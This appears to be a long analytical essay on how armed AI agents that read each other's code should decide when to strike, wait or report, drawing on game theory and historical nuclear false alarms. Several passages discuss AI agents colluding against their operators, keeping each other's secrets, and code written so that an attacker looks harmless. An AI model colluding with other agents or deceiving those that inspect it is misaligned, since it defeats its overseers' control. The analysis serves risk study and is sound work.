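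Under a lenient default, A doesn't strike in a standoff. The default gives A no reason to help B, keep B's secrets or join B's plans. A could hold its fire and immediately send its operators everything it knows about B. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether language models that compete with each other will accept a secret tool after being told that it is unfair to the others. Both partners have to consent before they can use the tool, so an agent can refuse without attacking anyone.

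The reasons for leniency don't carry over to reporting either. A mistaken strike is very harmful and A can't take it back, whereas a needless report wastes somebody's time. Suppose that a needless report does 1 unit of harm and failing to report a real plot does 20. By the same rule that set the threshold for striking at 75%, A should report whenever it thinks a plot is more than about 5% likely. An agent can therefore sensibly be lenient about using force while reporting even slight suspicions to its operators.

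But the distinction between holding back and helping doesn't settle every case, because holding back can itself cause harm. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) notes that pricing agents built on language models can drift towards prices above the competitive level without anyone instructing them to. Each firm refrains from undercutting the other, and customers pay more. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) counts such tacit coordination, which requires no messages between the agents, as collusion if it is secret, breaks the rules the system's designer intended and benefits the agents at others' expense.

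Whether a lenient default makes sense depends on who would gain from the fight. Customers benefit from a price war, and humans benefit when one AI agent exposes another, but hardly anyone on either coast benefits from a battle between drone fleets. The default makes sense only in the last kind of case, and it could still go wrong there. If agent A is guarding a harbour that agent B has come to rob, A's restraint would suit both agents and harm the people who depend on A. If A's operators chose the lenient default and know when it applies, A isn't secretly breaking their rules by holding back, but the operators may still have chosen badly.

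The strict default doesn't prevent collusion either. Two DUPOCs with large budgets cooperate with each other, so in the reporting game both keep quiet, while two CUPODs report each other. Among the eight programs Duclaux and colleagues studied, only DUPOC appeared in every fully cooperative equilibrium they found. Verification helps agents trust each other, whatever they are planning. Duclaux and colleagues suggest controlling how much agents can learn about one another, since more transparency led to more cooperation in their experiments. But that would also remove the information that lets agents in a standoff avoid a war. Ideally, A and B could read each other's rules for using force without learning whether the other would report them, but this may not be possible if one neural network makes both decisions.

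## The case for delay, confirmation and forces that can wait

A third view of the disputed coast is that A's designers made their mistake long before minute ten. A fleet that has to choose between peace and war based on a prediction nobody trusts is badly designed, whichever default it uses. The remedy is to build a fleet that can safely wait. Schelling wanted nuclear forces that could wait, and most of the methods for building them come from nuclear strategy.

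An agent that waits, however, is holding back for the time being, just as a lenient agent does. If B attacks while A is still checking, A gets the same payoff as if it had cooperated and been attacked. Waiting helps A only if it learns more in the meantime or could withstand an attack.

### Confirmation and retaliation

The United States watches for missiles with two kinds of sensor. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the warheads minutes later, when they rise above the horizon. Sunlight on clouds can fool a satellite and a flock of birds can fool a radar, but a crew that checks one sensor against the other would be fooled only if both errors happened at once and seemed to show the same attack. If each sensor is as good as A's detector and their errors are unrelated, requiring both to detect an attack makes false alarms 100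 times rarer and raises the share of missed attacks only from 1% to 2%.

Running the same model three times on B's code does not give A independent confirmation. Pointing a camera at B's drones to see whether they are carrying warheads would come closer. The readings also have to stay separate until somebody compares them. In 1979, training data got into the computers behind the American warning displays, and several command posts saw the same imaginary attack. And confirmation takes time. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but one launched from a submarine near the coast may take ten or fifteen minutes, which leaves very little time to confirm a radar warning.

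A side that can hit back after an attack depends much less on warning. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence depends on how many weapons would survive an enemy's first strike and still reach their targets, not on how many a country owns in peacetime. Countries usually rely on missile submarines for this because they are hard to find.

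In the version of the fear game where a surprise attack by B would cost A 1,000, A should strike if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 6%. If A keeps half its drones dispersed at sea, so that a surprise attack would cost it only 85, a little more than the 80 it would lose in a mutual attack, the threshold rises to 60/65, or about 92%. A knows no more about B than before, but wrongly expecting B not to attack would now do it much less harm.

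The drones at sea also weaken the strategists' objection that a lenient default invites attack. B is deterred by the expectation that A would fire back, which is a separate decision from whether A fires now. In the temptation game, B gets 3 by attacking while A holds back, and 2 from peace. If A's reply would reduce B's payoff by 5, and B thinks A will manage to reply with probability q, B's expected payoff from attacking is 3 − 5q, which is worse than peace whenever q is above 20%. A's waiting at minute ten doesn't change this payoff, so A can wait through any number of ambiguous signals without making an attack more attractive, provided that enough of its fleet would survive and that it could tell who had attacked.

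An attack that has landed is also much easier to identify than one that is coming, so a side that retaliates only afterwards will rarely start a war by accident. B might still doubt that A would retaliate, since retaliation can't undo the damage. An AI agent may have an advantage over a government here, if B can read the part of the agent's code that orders retaliation.

### Missiles off alert, and the case for launching on warning

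A country that doesn't need to launch quickly can make quick launches impossible. This is called de-alerting, and it can mean storing warheads apart from their missiles or disabling part of the launch mechanism, so that preparing a launch takes hours or days. George H. W. Bush took American bombers off alert in 1991. Governments also try to prevent alarms. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive. In 1988 they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any long-range ballistic missile, and to name the launch and impact areas. Such a notice works only if it reaches the people watching the radar. When Norway launched a research rocket in 1995, its notice didn't reach Russia's radar operators.

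"Launching on warning" means firing back when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. The Union of Concerned Scientists wants the United States to give up this policy. Defenders of the policy reply that an enemy knows where every missile silo is, because silos don't move. They argue that the enemy has less reason to attack the silos if the missiles might be gone before its warheads arrive.

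Defenders also think that de-alerting could make a crisis worse. The US Defense Department's *Nuclear Posture Review Report* (2010) considered keeping fewer missiles on alert, and concluded that an adversary might then have a reason to attack before the United States had put them back on alert. The same could happen off the disputed coast. Suppose both fleets remove their batteries, and refitting them takes two hours. If A sees B refitting, it will start too, and whichever fleet finishes first can destroy the other on the ground, so both sides were safer with their batteries in place.

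This is a good argument against de-alerting weapons that an enemy could destroy. It is weaker when plenty would survive, and the department said in its 2022 review that the United States doesn't rely on launching under attack because its forces can withstand a first blow. If that is true, the country would lose little by ruling out launching under attack. Defenders of the option would answer that submarines may not stay hidden forever and that an enemy might cut the links that carry their orders. China seems to share some of these worries. For decades it relied on a small force that would retaliate after an attack, but the Defense Department reports that it is moving towards launching on warning. The disagreement is mostly about how many weapons would survive and how sure anyone can be of the number.

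### Checking for longer

Agents that read each other's code have their own ways to put off a guess. A program with the "further delay" action that Critch and colleagues mention might look like this:

```
WAIT(k), facing program X:
    until time runs out:
        if a search finds a proof, at most k characters long, that X will cooperate: cooperate
        if a search finds a proof, at most k characters long, that X will defect: defect
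        otherwise: raise k and search again
    when time runs out: ?
```

More time helps very little if the search simply tries every string in order of length. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, each extra character multiplies the number of strings by 100, so a search that finishes one length after ten minutes will cover only about 1% of the strings one character longer in the next ten. Better provers are faster, but there may be no proof about a large neural network short enough for any of them to find. In that case, A needs a different kind of information.

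B could supply it without revealing everything. Suppose B's designers put a short, readable program between the neural network and the weapons, and this program blocks any order to fire unless B's own drones have come under attack. A then has to understand only the program, not the network. B can keep its tactics secret, along with the positions of its drones, which A could destroy if it knew where they were. But B can no longer strike first, even if it expects an attack, so it can accept this restriction only if it could survive A's first strike. A also needs some assurance that the program actually controls the weapons.

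Each side may be unwilling to disclose information first. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study programs that reveal private information only if the other side's program has made suitable commitments. They prove that, under certain conditions, such programs can reach outcomes in which neither side could do better without the other doing worse.

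A can also check by simulating B, and how useful this is depends on how uncertain A is. In the original fear game, an agent that sees a 50% chance of attack expects −50 from holding back. With a perfect simulation of B, it would hold back against a peaceful B and strike an attacker, for an average of −40, so the simulation is worth up to 10 points. If the chance of an attack is one in 10, the simulation is worth 2 points, and if it is one in 10,000, it is worth 0.002. A lenient agent loses almost nothing by skipping the check when attackers are that rare.

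Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, examine games in which one player can give up some payoff to simulate the other. This option can make both players better off when the only obstacle to cooperation is a lack of trust in the simulated player. They also find games in which it leaves both worse off, so making checks easier doesn't always help.

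### Agreeing beforehand on a less harmful fight

If all the checking fails and the fleets fight anyway, their owners could have agreed in advance on a less destructive way to fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, studied agreements like this between people who leave their decisions to agents. A Pareto improvement is a change that helps somebody and harms nobody, and it is "safe" if this holds whatever the agents would have done.

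*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) extends the idea to programs that read each other. A change to the two programs is a safe Pareto improvement if, whatever programs the players started with, neither does worse after it, and at least one does better in at least one case. The paper builds such changes by "renegotiation", in which a function maps each pair of actions to an outcome at least as good for both players. In outline, each program computes how the two would have acted by default, and they switch to a better outcome if they agree on one.

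Suppose the drone fleets' owners agree to replace explosive warheads with jammers that bring drones down without destroying anything else. This is a more modest promise than never attacking, and inspectors can check a warhead much more easily than a neural network. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's are the same with the sides swapped.

| A | B | With explosives | With jammers |
|---|---|---|---|
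| cooperates | cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | −60 | −20 |
| cooperates | defects | −100 | −60 |
| defects | defects | −80 | −30 |

Each owner does better with jammers if there is a fight, and no worse if there isn't. With a 90% chance of peace, a 6% chance of a mutual attack and a 2% chance of each one-sided attack, A's average loss falls from 8 points to 3.4. The combined harm of a false alarm falls from 160 to 80.

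The agreement is safe only if the agents keep making the same choices as before. With the milder payoffs, A's threshold for striking drops from 75% to 20/(20 + 30), or 40%. An agent that thinks an attack is 50% likely would hold back if the warheads were explosive but strike if they were jammers, so switching to jammers would lead to fights that the explosives would have prevented. The owners therefore have to instruct both agents to decide as if the warheads were still explosive, and each owner has to be able to check that the other has done so. This is again a question about code, though a narrower one than what B will do.

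### Hotlines for AI

Governments have begun setting up the same kinds of safeguards for AI. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Peru to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). At talks in Switzerland earlier that year, the Chinese delegation had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic.

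In September 2026, after Xi's state visit to Washington, the US and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the accompanying talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

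The channel will need its own threshold for reporting incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An early message that an intrusion was an accident could stop the other side from treating it as an attack, though neither example involves a standoff between armed agents.

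On 20 November Bessent announced a broader agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement appeared in no written statement after the talks. A Czech article, volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, adds that China's account of the meeting mentioned keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems. The Americans had not explained whether a commander must approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. If approving the whole operation is enough, a commander could approve the one off the disputed coast an hour before the fleets met, and A could still attack based on its own reading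 of B's code.

The ordinary military channels are further along. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington early in November 2026, and another in Shanghai later that month on unsafe encounters at sea. They were also making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the United States, China and Russia promised that same month to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable.

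### When waiting fails

Delay works badly if the first side to move can disable the other. Suppose that A would lose 1,000 if caught unprepared, and that A already thinks an attack is 80% likely. Waiting for one more reading is then better than striking at once only if a real attack would have less than about a 0.6% chance of landing before the reading arrives. Dispersing the fleet fixes this, but somebody has to do it years before the standoff, and some systems may not be able to. An agent that runs in a single data centre can't disperse unless its operators have already set up copies elsewhere.

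The opponent can also use the waiting time. Suppose A would lose 100 in a surprise attack at minute ten, as in the original game, but B spends the delay moving its drones into better positions, so that the loss grows by 90 points a minute. A's threshold for striking falls from 75% to 35% one minute later, 11% after five minutes and 6% after ten. If A thinks the chance of an attack is 10% and learns nothing new, it will hold back at minute ten but strike before minute sixteen, solely because of the delay. A could protect itself by waiting only as long as both fleets stay where they are. If B moved anyway, A would have some new evidence about B.

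Human review is the other weak point, because machines may act too fast for it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries. He thinks that without clear limits on which decisions belong to people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A commander who has forty seconds to approve A's reading of B, and sees only what A shows him, can't confirm that reading the way a second kind of sensor could. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists failures in consulting overseers among the reasons AI systems that try to do what people want might still get into conflicts those people would reject.

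People can still decide in advance what an agent should do when nobody has time to ask them, by filling in the last line of WAIT. If A's fleet could survive a first strike, the right entry is "cooperate" unless A thinks an attack is more than 92% likely. If the fleet couldn't survive, the designers must again choose between a lenient and a strict default, and the ten minutes A spent waiting may have made that choice harder.

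## False alarms and missed attacks in military warning systems

Anyone filling in the last line of WAIT needs to know how often alarming predictions are wrong and what catches the mistakes. No such record exists for AI agents. The closest one comes from officers who watched for nuclear missiles, and from ships' crews and air-defence units who had minutes to decide whether an aircraft was attacking them. No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, but some of the ships and air-defence units fired on harmless aircraft, and at other times officers explained away real warnings.

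### Counting the warnings

In 1979, officers at four American command posts held a "missile display conference" by telephone whenever a satellite or radar detected a possible missile launch. If the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that judges missile warnings, saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in more senior officers. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president. After a run of false alarms, Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported to the US Senate how often each kind of conference was held, in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

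| January 1979 to June 1980 | Number |
|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 3,703 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 4 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 |

The 147 possible threats come to about two a week, and none of them was an attack.

Two of the four threat assessment conferences were about real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar picked up a falling piece of a rocket and reported a missile launch from a submarine. National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how William Odom, an aide to the president's national security adviser, took the call at home and wondered how to use the "remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed to be on a course that could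 reach the United States. Faults in NORAD's own computers caused the other two conferences. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors, lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980, apparently by mistake.

The count is incomplete because NORAD kept no records of false data from its equipment before June 1980, though it told the senators that this happened two or three times a year. GAO found in 1985 that false reports were still occurring despite repairs. The Soviet record is much thinner. Almost no documents are available, so *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) relies mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. These describe a warning system that often broke down and operators who knew that it did.

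### Test data on live screens, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens showed a massive Soviet attack at all four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon, the Pentagon's backup centre and the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, the pattern was unmistakably an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missile silos, and because every post could see it, it didn't look like a local fault. Missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. At least ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without the president on board.

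Some officers were sceptical from the beginning because relations with Moscow were fairly calm at the time. They contacted the radar sites, but neither the radars nor the satellites had detected anything. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the leaders decided against retaliation after about six minutes.

Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed over to the live displays. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander reported that his staff couldn't reproduce the failure. Hartinger (1980) left open whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault. The four posts agreed only because they were all showing the same simulation.

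At the White House, the alarm may have looked much worse. Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, recounted what Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, had told him. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom phoned a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to the alarm of 3 June 1980. Because the story is second-hand and its date uncertain, it is weak evidence of how near Carter came to a decision. It does suggest that Brzezinski had not yet heard the doubts of the officers who could see the sensor data.

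Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained privately that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger". His own forces had made a similar mistake the year before. According to Podvig, the commander of a radar station in the Soviet Far East ran its main computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the system worked. He had not told his superiors, and an imaginary attack from China appeared at every command centre above him, up to the General Staff. A higher command centre called off the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed.

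### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros for the number of missiles. In the spring of 1980, a faulty 46-cent computer chip began randomly changing some of the zeros to 2s. On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds and the Pentagon's backup centre showed 9,000, a figure that random 2s don't quite explain. Nobody acted on these numbers, but NORAD began an investigation.

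The next failure, early on 3 June, lasted much longer. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs the sequence from declassified accounts, which disagree on some details.

| Time | Command post | Missiles on the display |
|---|---|---|
| 2:25 | SAC | 2, then 200, launched from submarines |
| 2:31 | SAC | 2,020, launched from land |
| 2:37 | Pentagon | 200, launched from submarines |
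| after 2:39 | Pentagon | 220, launched from land, all of which had already landed |

Two minutes after the first display, SAC ordered its bomber crews to their planes to start the engines. Hart and Goldwater report that SAC had phoned NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. NORAD's screens never showed the false numbers because NORAD received its data by another route, and it could not see what it was sending to everybody else.

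All the command posts concluded within minutes that the numbers were wrong, because the satellites and radars had detected nothing, the sequence made no sense as an attack, and the posts were seeing different things. In November, when every screen had shown the same attack, more aircraft took off.

The incident nevertheless went on for more than half an hour. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which automatically triggered the take-off of an airborne command post in the Pacific. The senators accepted that he called the conference to end the incident formally. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* finds that explanation far too generous, since NORAD had already given the all-clear several times. It argues that the officers were following checklists that gave them no way to record that they didn't trust the display.

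Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings came back. A program that was supposed to catch the error didn't. SAC's crews started their engines again, even though everybody now knew the system was producing false data, and SAC stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States hadn't been close to nuclear war, because people had corrected the machines and starting the engines was a modest precaution, many steps away from an attack. GAO, however, wrote that the false messages had nearly caused an international crisis, and told Congress four years later that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators seem to be right that a launch wasn't close, since nobody involved appears to have considered one. But their confidence in human judgment fits the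 second alarm less well, because SAC repeated its response to a fault it already knew about.

Until June 1980, SAC required its duty officer to alert the bombers on any indication of an attack. It then changed the rule so that, in most circumstances, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming straight from the sensors.

### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, an alarm went off at the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites, south of Moscow. The computer indicated a missile launch from the United States, and soon four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had his crew check the equipment and software, and they found nothing wrong. But the satellite's pictures didn't confirm a launch, and Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

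Petrov judged the alarm false because he didn't expect a surprise attack, even though relations with Washington were terrible, and he thought a real one would involve far more than five missiles. He also knew that the satellite system was new and had flaws. He decided in less than five minutes, and later spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut".

The most likely cause was a chance alignment. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, worked out that the satellite, the sun and the missile fields around an air force base in Montana were in a straight line at that moment. Around the equinox, high clouds could reflect sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it would look like a rocket's flame. The designers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to avoid glare from the sun. The computer counted more missiles as more clouds reflected sunlight, so all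 five reported launches came from a single error. The following year, the Soviet Union apparently stationed another satellite where it could watch the same missile fields from a very different angle.

How close this came to a nuclear launch is disputed. BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* says that Soviet protocol was to retaliate, and that Petrov decided not to report the warning to his superiors. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command systems, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had received a report of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

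Podvig disputes much of this. The alarm probably went automatically up the chain to the General Staff, and Petrov's assessment followed it. Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and then strike back, so the leaders would normally have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. On an alarm alone, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which makes it possible to send a launch order but doesn't launch anything. Podvig also found no evidence that the higher command centres were inclined to believe the warning, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false without Petrov.

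Podvig's account is more persuasive because he explains what each level of command could do. It is weaker on how leaders would have behaved when frightened, and he acknowledges that the surviving record is incomplete. Petrov couldn't know what would happen if he confirmed the attack.

### A research rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists in northern Norway launched a rocket to study the upper atmosphere. It rose to about 1,500 kilometres on a path towards the North Pole, in view of a Russian early-warning radar. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022), the rocket's altitude and range resembled those of a Trident, a missile carried by American submarines. The rocket was also much larger than any the Norwegians had launched from that site before. Norway had announced the launch weeks in advance,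 but the radar crew didn't know about it.

The radar's alarm appears to have reached a command centre in Moscow, but it is unclear who there realised the mistake, or when. A Russian news agency reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down, but withdrew the story an hour later. The report could not have been true, because Russia had no missile defences in the area. The next day, President Boris Yeltsin announced that he had used his "nuclear suitcase", the terminal for talking to his commanders and authorising the preliminary command.

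EUCOM, the US military command for Europe, describes a few minutes of tension in which Russia almost launched a nuclear attack. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin's nuclear suitcase was in use that day. No disinterested source with knowledge of the events has confirmed that it was, and there is some evidence that officials showed Yeltsin how it worked the day after. Even if he used it, no account suggests that he issued the preliminary command. Of the four cases, this one offers the least evidence about how people catch an error, since the best-known part of the story may not have happened.

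### Alarms that led to shooting

Three weeks before Petrov's alarm, a fighter from the Soviet Air Defence Forces, which included Petrov's unit, shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace. The Soviets had mistaken it for a spy plane, and all 269 people on board died.

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf after mistaking it for a fighter, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew radioed several warnings, most of them on a military frequency that airliners don't monitor, and took the lack of a reply as a sign that the plane was hostile. Some of the crew also reported that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the ship's recordings show that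 it was climbing. The *Vincennes* fired two missiles about seven minutes after the plane took off.

An earlier missed attack had contributed to this. In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at another American warship, the *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. The crew had watched the jet approach without shooting. American captains in the Gulf then received new orders that stressed protecting their ships.

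On 8 January 2020, Iran had just fired missiles at American forces in Iraq and was expecting retaliation. An air-defence unit near Tehran detected Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 soon after it took off. According to Iran's investigation, the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it properly, so the airliner seemed to be coming from the wrong direction. The operator mistook it for a hostile missile, could not reach his command centre, and fired, killing all 176 people on board.

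Both crews in effect followed a strict default. They asked for reassurance, heard nothing and fired. The stakes help explain why they did so when the missile watchers didn't. Firing on a false alarm would not endanger the captain of the *Vincennes* in the next few minutes, whereas missing a real attack might sink his ship, so even a modest probability of attack seemed to justify firing. That calculation left out the passengers, who bore the harm. A nuclear launch on a false alarm, by contrast, would have brought retaliation on the country that launched. Both crews were also close to fighting that was under way or expected at any moment, so they had more reason to think an attack likely. Fewer people also had to agree before they could fire.

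The fleets off the disputed coast may have more in common with the *Vincennes* than with NORAD. They are armed, close together and expecting trouble, and a single agent can fire. The fact that no false alarm has started a nuclear war is therefore weak evidence of how A would behave if its designers gave it the same incentives as a ship's captain.

### Warnings explained away

Early on 7 December 1941, two American soldiers in Hawaii were practising on a mobile radar set when they saw a very large group of aircraft approaching from the north. They phoned the information centre shortly after seven. The officer there, Kermit Tyler, knew that American bombers were due from California that morning and told them not to worry about it. The aircraft were Japanese, and they reached Pearl Harbor about fifty minutes later.

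Tyler reasoned much as Petrov did. Each had a new detection system that hadn't earned much trust and an innocent explanation that was usually right. Only Petrov's doubts were justified, but it is hard to find a difference in method that would have let them know this at the time. Petrov did have one more piece of evidence in the satellite pictures, and an attack with five missiles would have been odd, whereas Tyler had no second sensor to check.

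In the autumn of 1973, Israel had considerable evidence of a coming attack. Egypt and Syria were massing troops on its borders, and the Soviet Union had begun flying the families of its advisers out of both countries. Israeli military intelligence interpreted the Egyptian movements as an exercise. It believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war until it had the aircraft to strike Israeli airfields, and that Syria wouldn't fight without Egypt. Israel had also mobilised that May for an attack that never came, which strengthened the position of the analysts who had said there would be no war. Egypt and Syria attacked on the afternoon of 6 October, and more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers died in the war that followed.

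False alarms therefore make misses more likely, because each one makes the next real alarm easier to dismiss. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo to Carter about the faulty chip, defence secretary Harold Brown said he was determined that repeated false alarms shouldn't cause a real one to be ignored.

Defenders of a strict default can fairly cite the surprise attacks on Pearl Harbor in 1941 and Israel in 1973, but neither was a failure to strike first. In Hawaii, fifty minutes' warning would have been enough to get fighters into the air and men to their guns. By the morning of 6 October 1973, a highly placed source had told Israel that war would begin that day. The prime minister, Golda Meir, approved a large mobilisation but refused a pre-emptive air strike, partly because she didn't want the United States to think Israel had started the war. Israel's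 losses were very heavy, but its forces recovered and eventually pushed the Egyptian and Syrian armies back.

The missed attacks are stronger evidence for preparing on weak signals than for striking on them. SAC's officers drew the same distinction when they ordered crews to start their engines, an order they could reverse a few minutes later. Preparing has risks too, because the other side can see it. After the June 1980 alarms, reporters asked whether another false alert could set off a chain reaction once Soviet officers saw American forces responding to it. The National Security Archive quotes an unnamed American official who could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as his own.

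### What one history can show

The fact that no false alarm has started a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If each of the four alarms above had a one in ten chance of ending in nuclear war, the world would still have come through all four about two times in three. With a one in five chance, it would have come through about 41% of the time. Four good outcomes are therefore compatible with both very dangerous and quite harmless alarms. The record may also be skewed, because a nuclear war might have left nobody to count the alarm that caused it.

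Researchers have estimated the risk of nuclear war by breaking it into steps, some of which have happened often enough to count. In an estimate published in 2008, Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford University, counted three events in fifty years that could have led to a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, a rate of 6% a year. One of the three did lead to such a crisis. He then assumed that such a crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon 10% to 50% of the time, and that this would grow into a full-scale war 10% to 50% of the time. Multiplying the four numbers gives a yearly risk of 0.02% to 0.5%.

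Hellman's estimate covers wars that grow out of a crisis, with or without a false alarm, and excludes false alarms in calm periods. The whole 25-fold range comes from the last two steps, which have never happened and so have no data. An estimate for false alarms alone would have the same problem, because the Senate's figures give a good idea of how often alarms occur, but not of how often leaders would believe one and launch.

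The circumstances of the four alarms suggest that they were relatively easy to handle. The two American alarms came in peacetime, and Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studied them, argued that officials might have done something much more dangerous if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Petrov's alarm did come at a tense time, but Podvig thinks it helped that Soviet officers expected a nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which made a sudden attack hard to believe. He thinks the most important safeguard may have been the decision not to rely on launching before any warhead had landed. That safeguard may not last, because since 2020 Russia's official doctrine has listed reliable data about a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons.

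People caught these false alarms when they had a second source of information, a reason to think an attack unlikely, and forces or procedures that let them wait. The crews who shot down the airliners lacked at least one of these, so the record doesn't show that people will reliably catch a false alarm.

### From missile warnings to code

The parts of this record most relevant to AI agents are the errors that shared a cause. In November 1979 one simulation produced false warnings at four command posts, and in 1983 sunlight reflected off clouds led a Soviet system to report five missiles. Three runs of one model on B's code could likewise all make the same mistake. Time is also short in both settings. SAC acted within two minutes and Petrov decided within five, so A's ten minutes are not unusually short. But an agent may have to decide in seconds, and a second source of information will help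 only if the agent's designers have connected it beforehand.

The assumption that real attacks are rare is less secure for AI systems. A missile officer in 1980 could know that the country had received thousands of warnings and no attacks, but A has no comparable record for B. If the fleets meet at a moment of real hostility, A's position may be closer to that of the Iranian air-defence crew than to Petrov's.

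A missile warning also concerns a launch that either has or hasn't already happened, and radar can check for missiles within minutes. A, by contrast, is trying to predict a decision that B hasn't made yet, and more time won't necessarily settle it. B's decision may also depend on what B expects A to do, whereas the clouds over Montana that caused Petrov's false alarm were unaffected by his actions.

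The largest difference between these cases and AI agents that read each other's code is that nobody designed the false alarms. Sunlight and a broken chip caused them, whereas B's designers write the code that A reads and can make an attacker look harmless. Somebody who wants a war between the fleets could also plant code that makes a peaceful agent look dangerous. Hart and Goldwater worried about something similar when they asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack if stray and erroneous data had come first. Petrov's argument that nobody starts a war with five missiles holds only as long as the attacker doesn't know that the defender believes it. In 1973, Egypt disguised its preparations as one more exercise, which may be the closest precedent in this history for code written to be misread.

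AI also makes it harder to rely on human doubt. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks what would have happened if SAC's officers had been looking at a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of a few odd numbers. A phone call to NORAD might not have helped, because NORAD might not have known how the AI had reached its conclusion.

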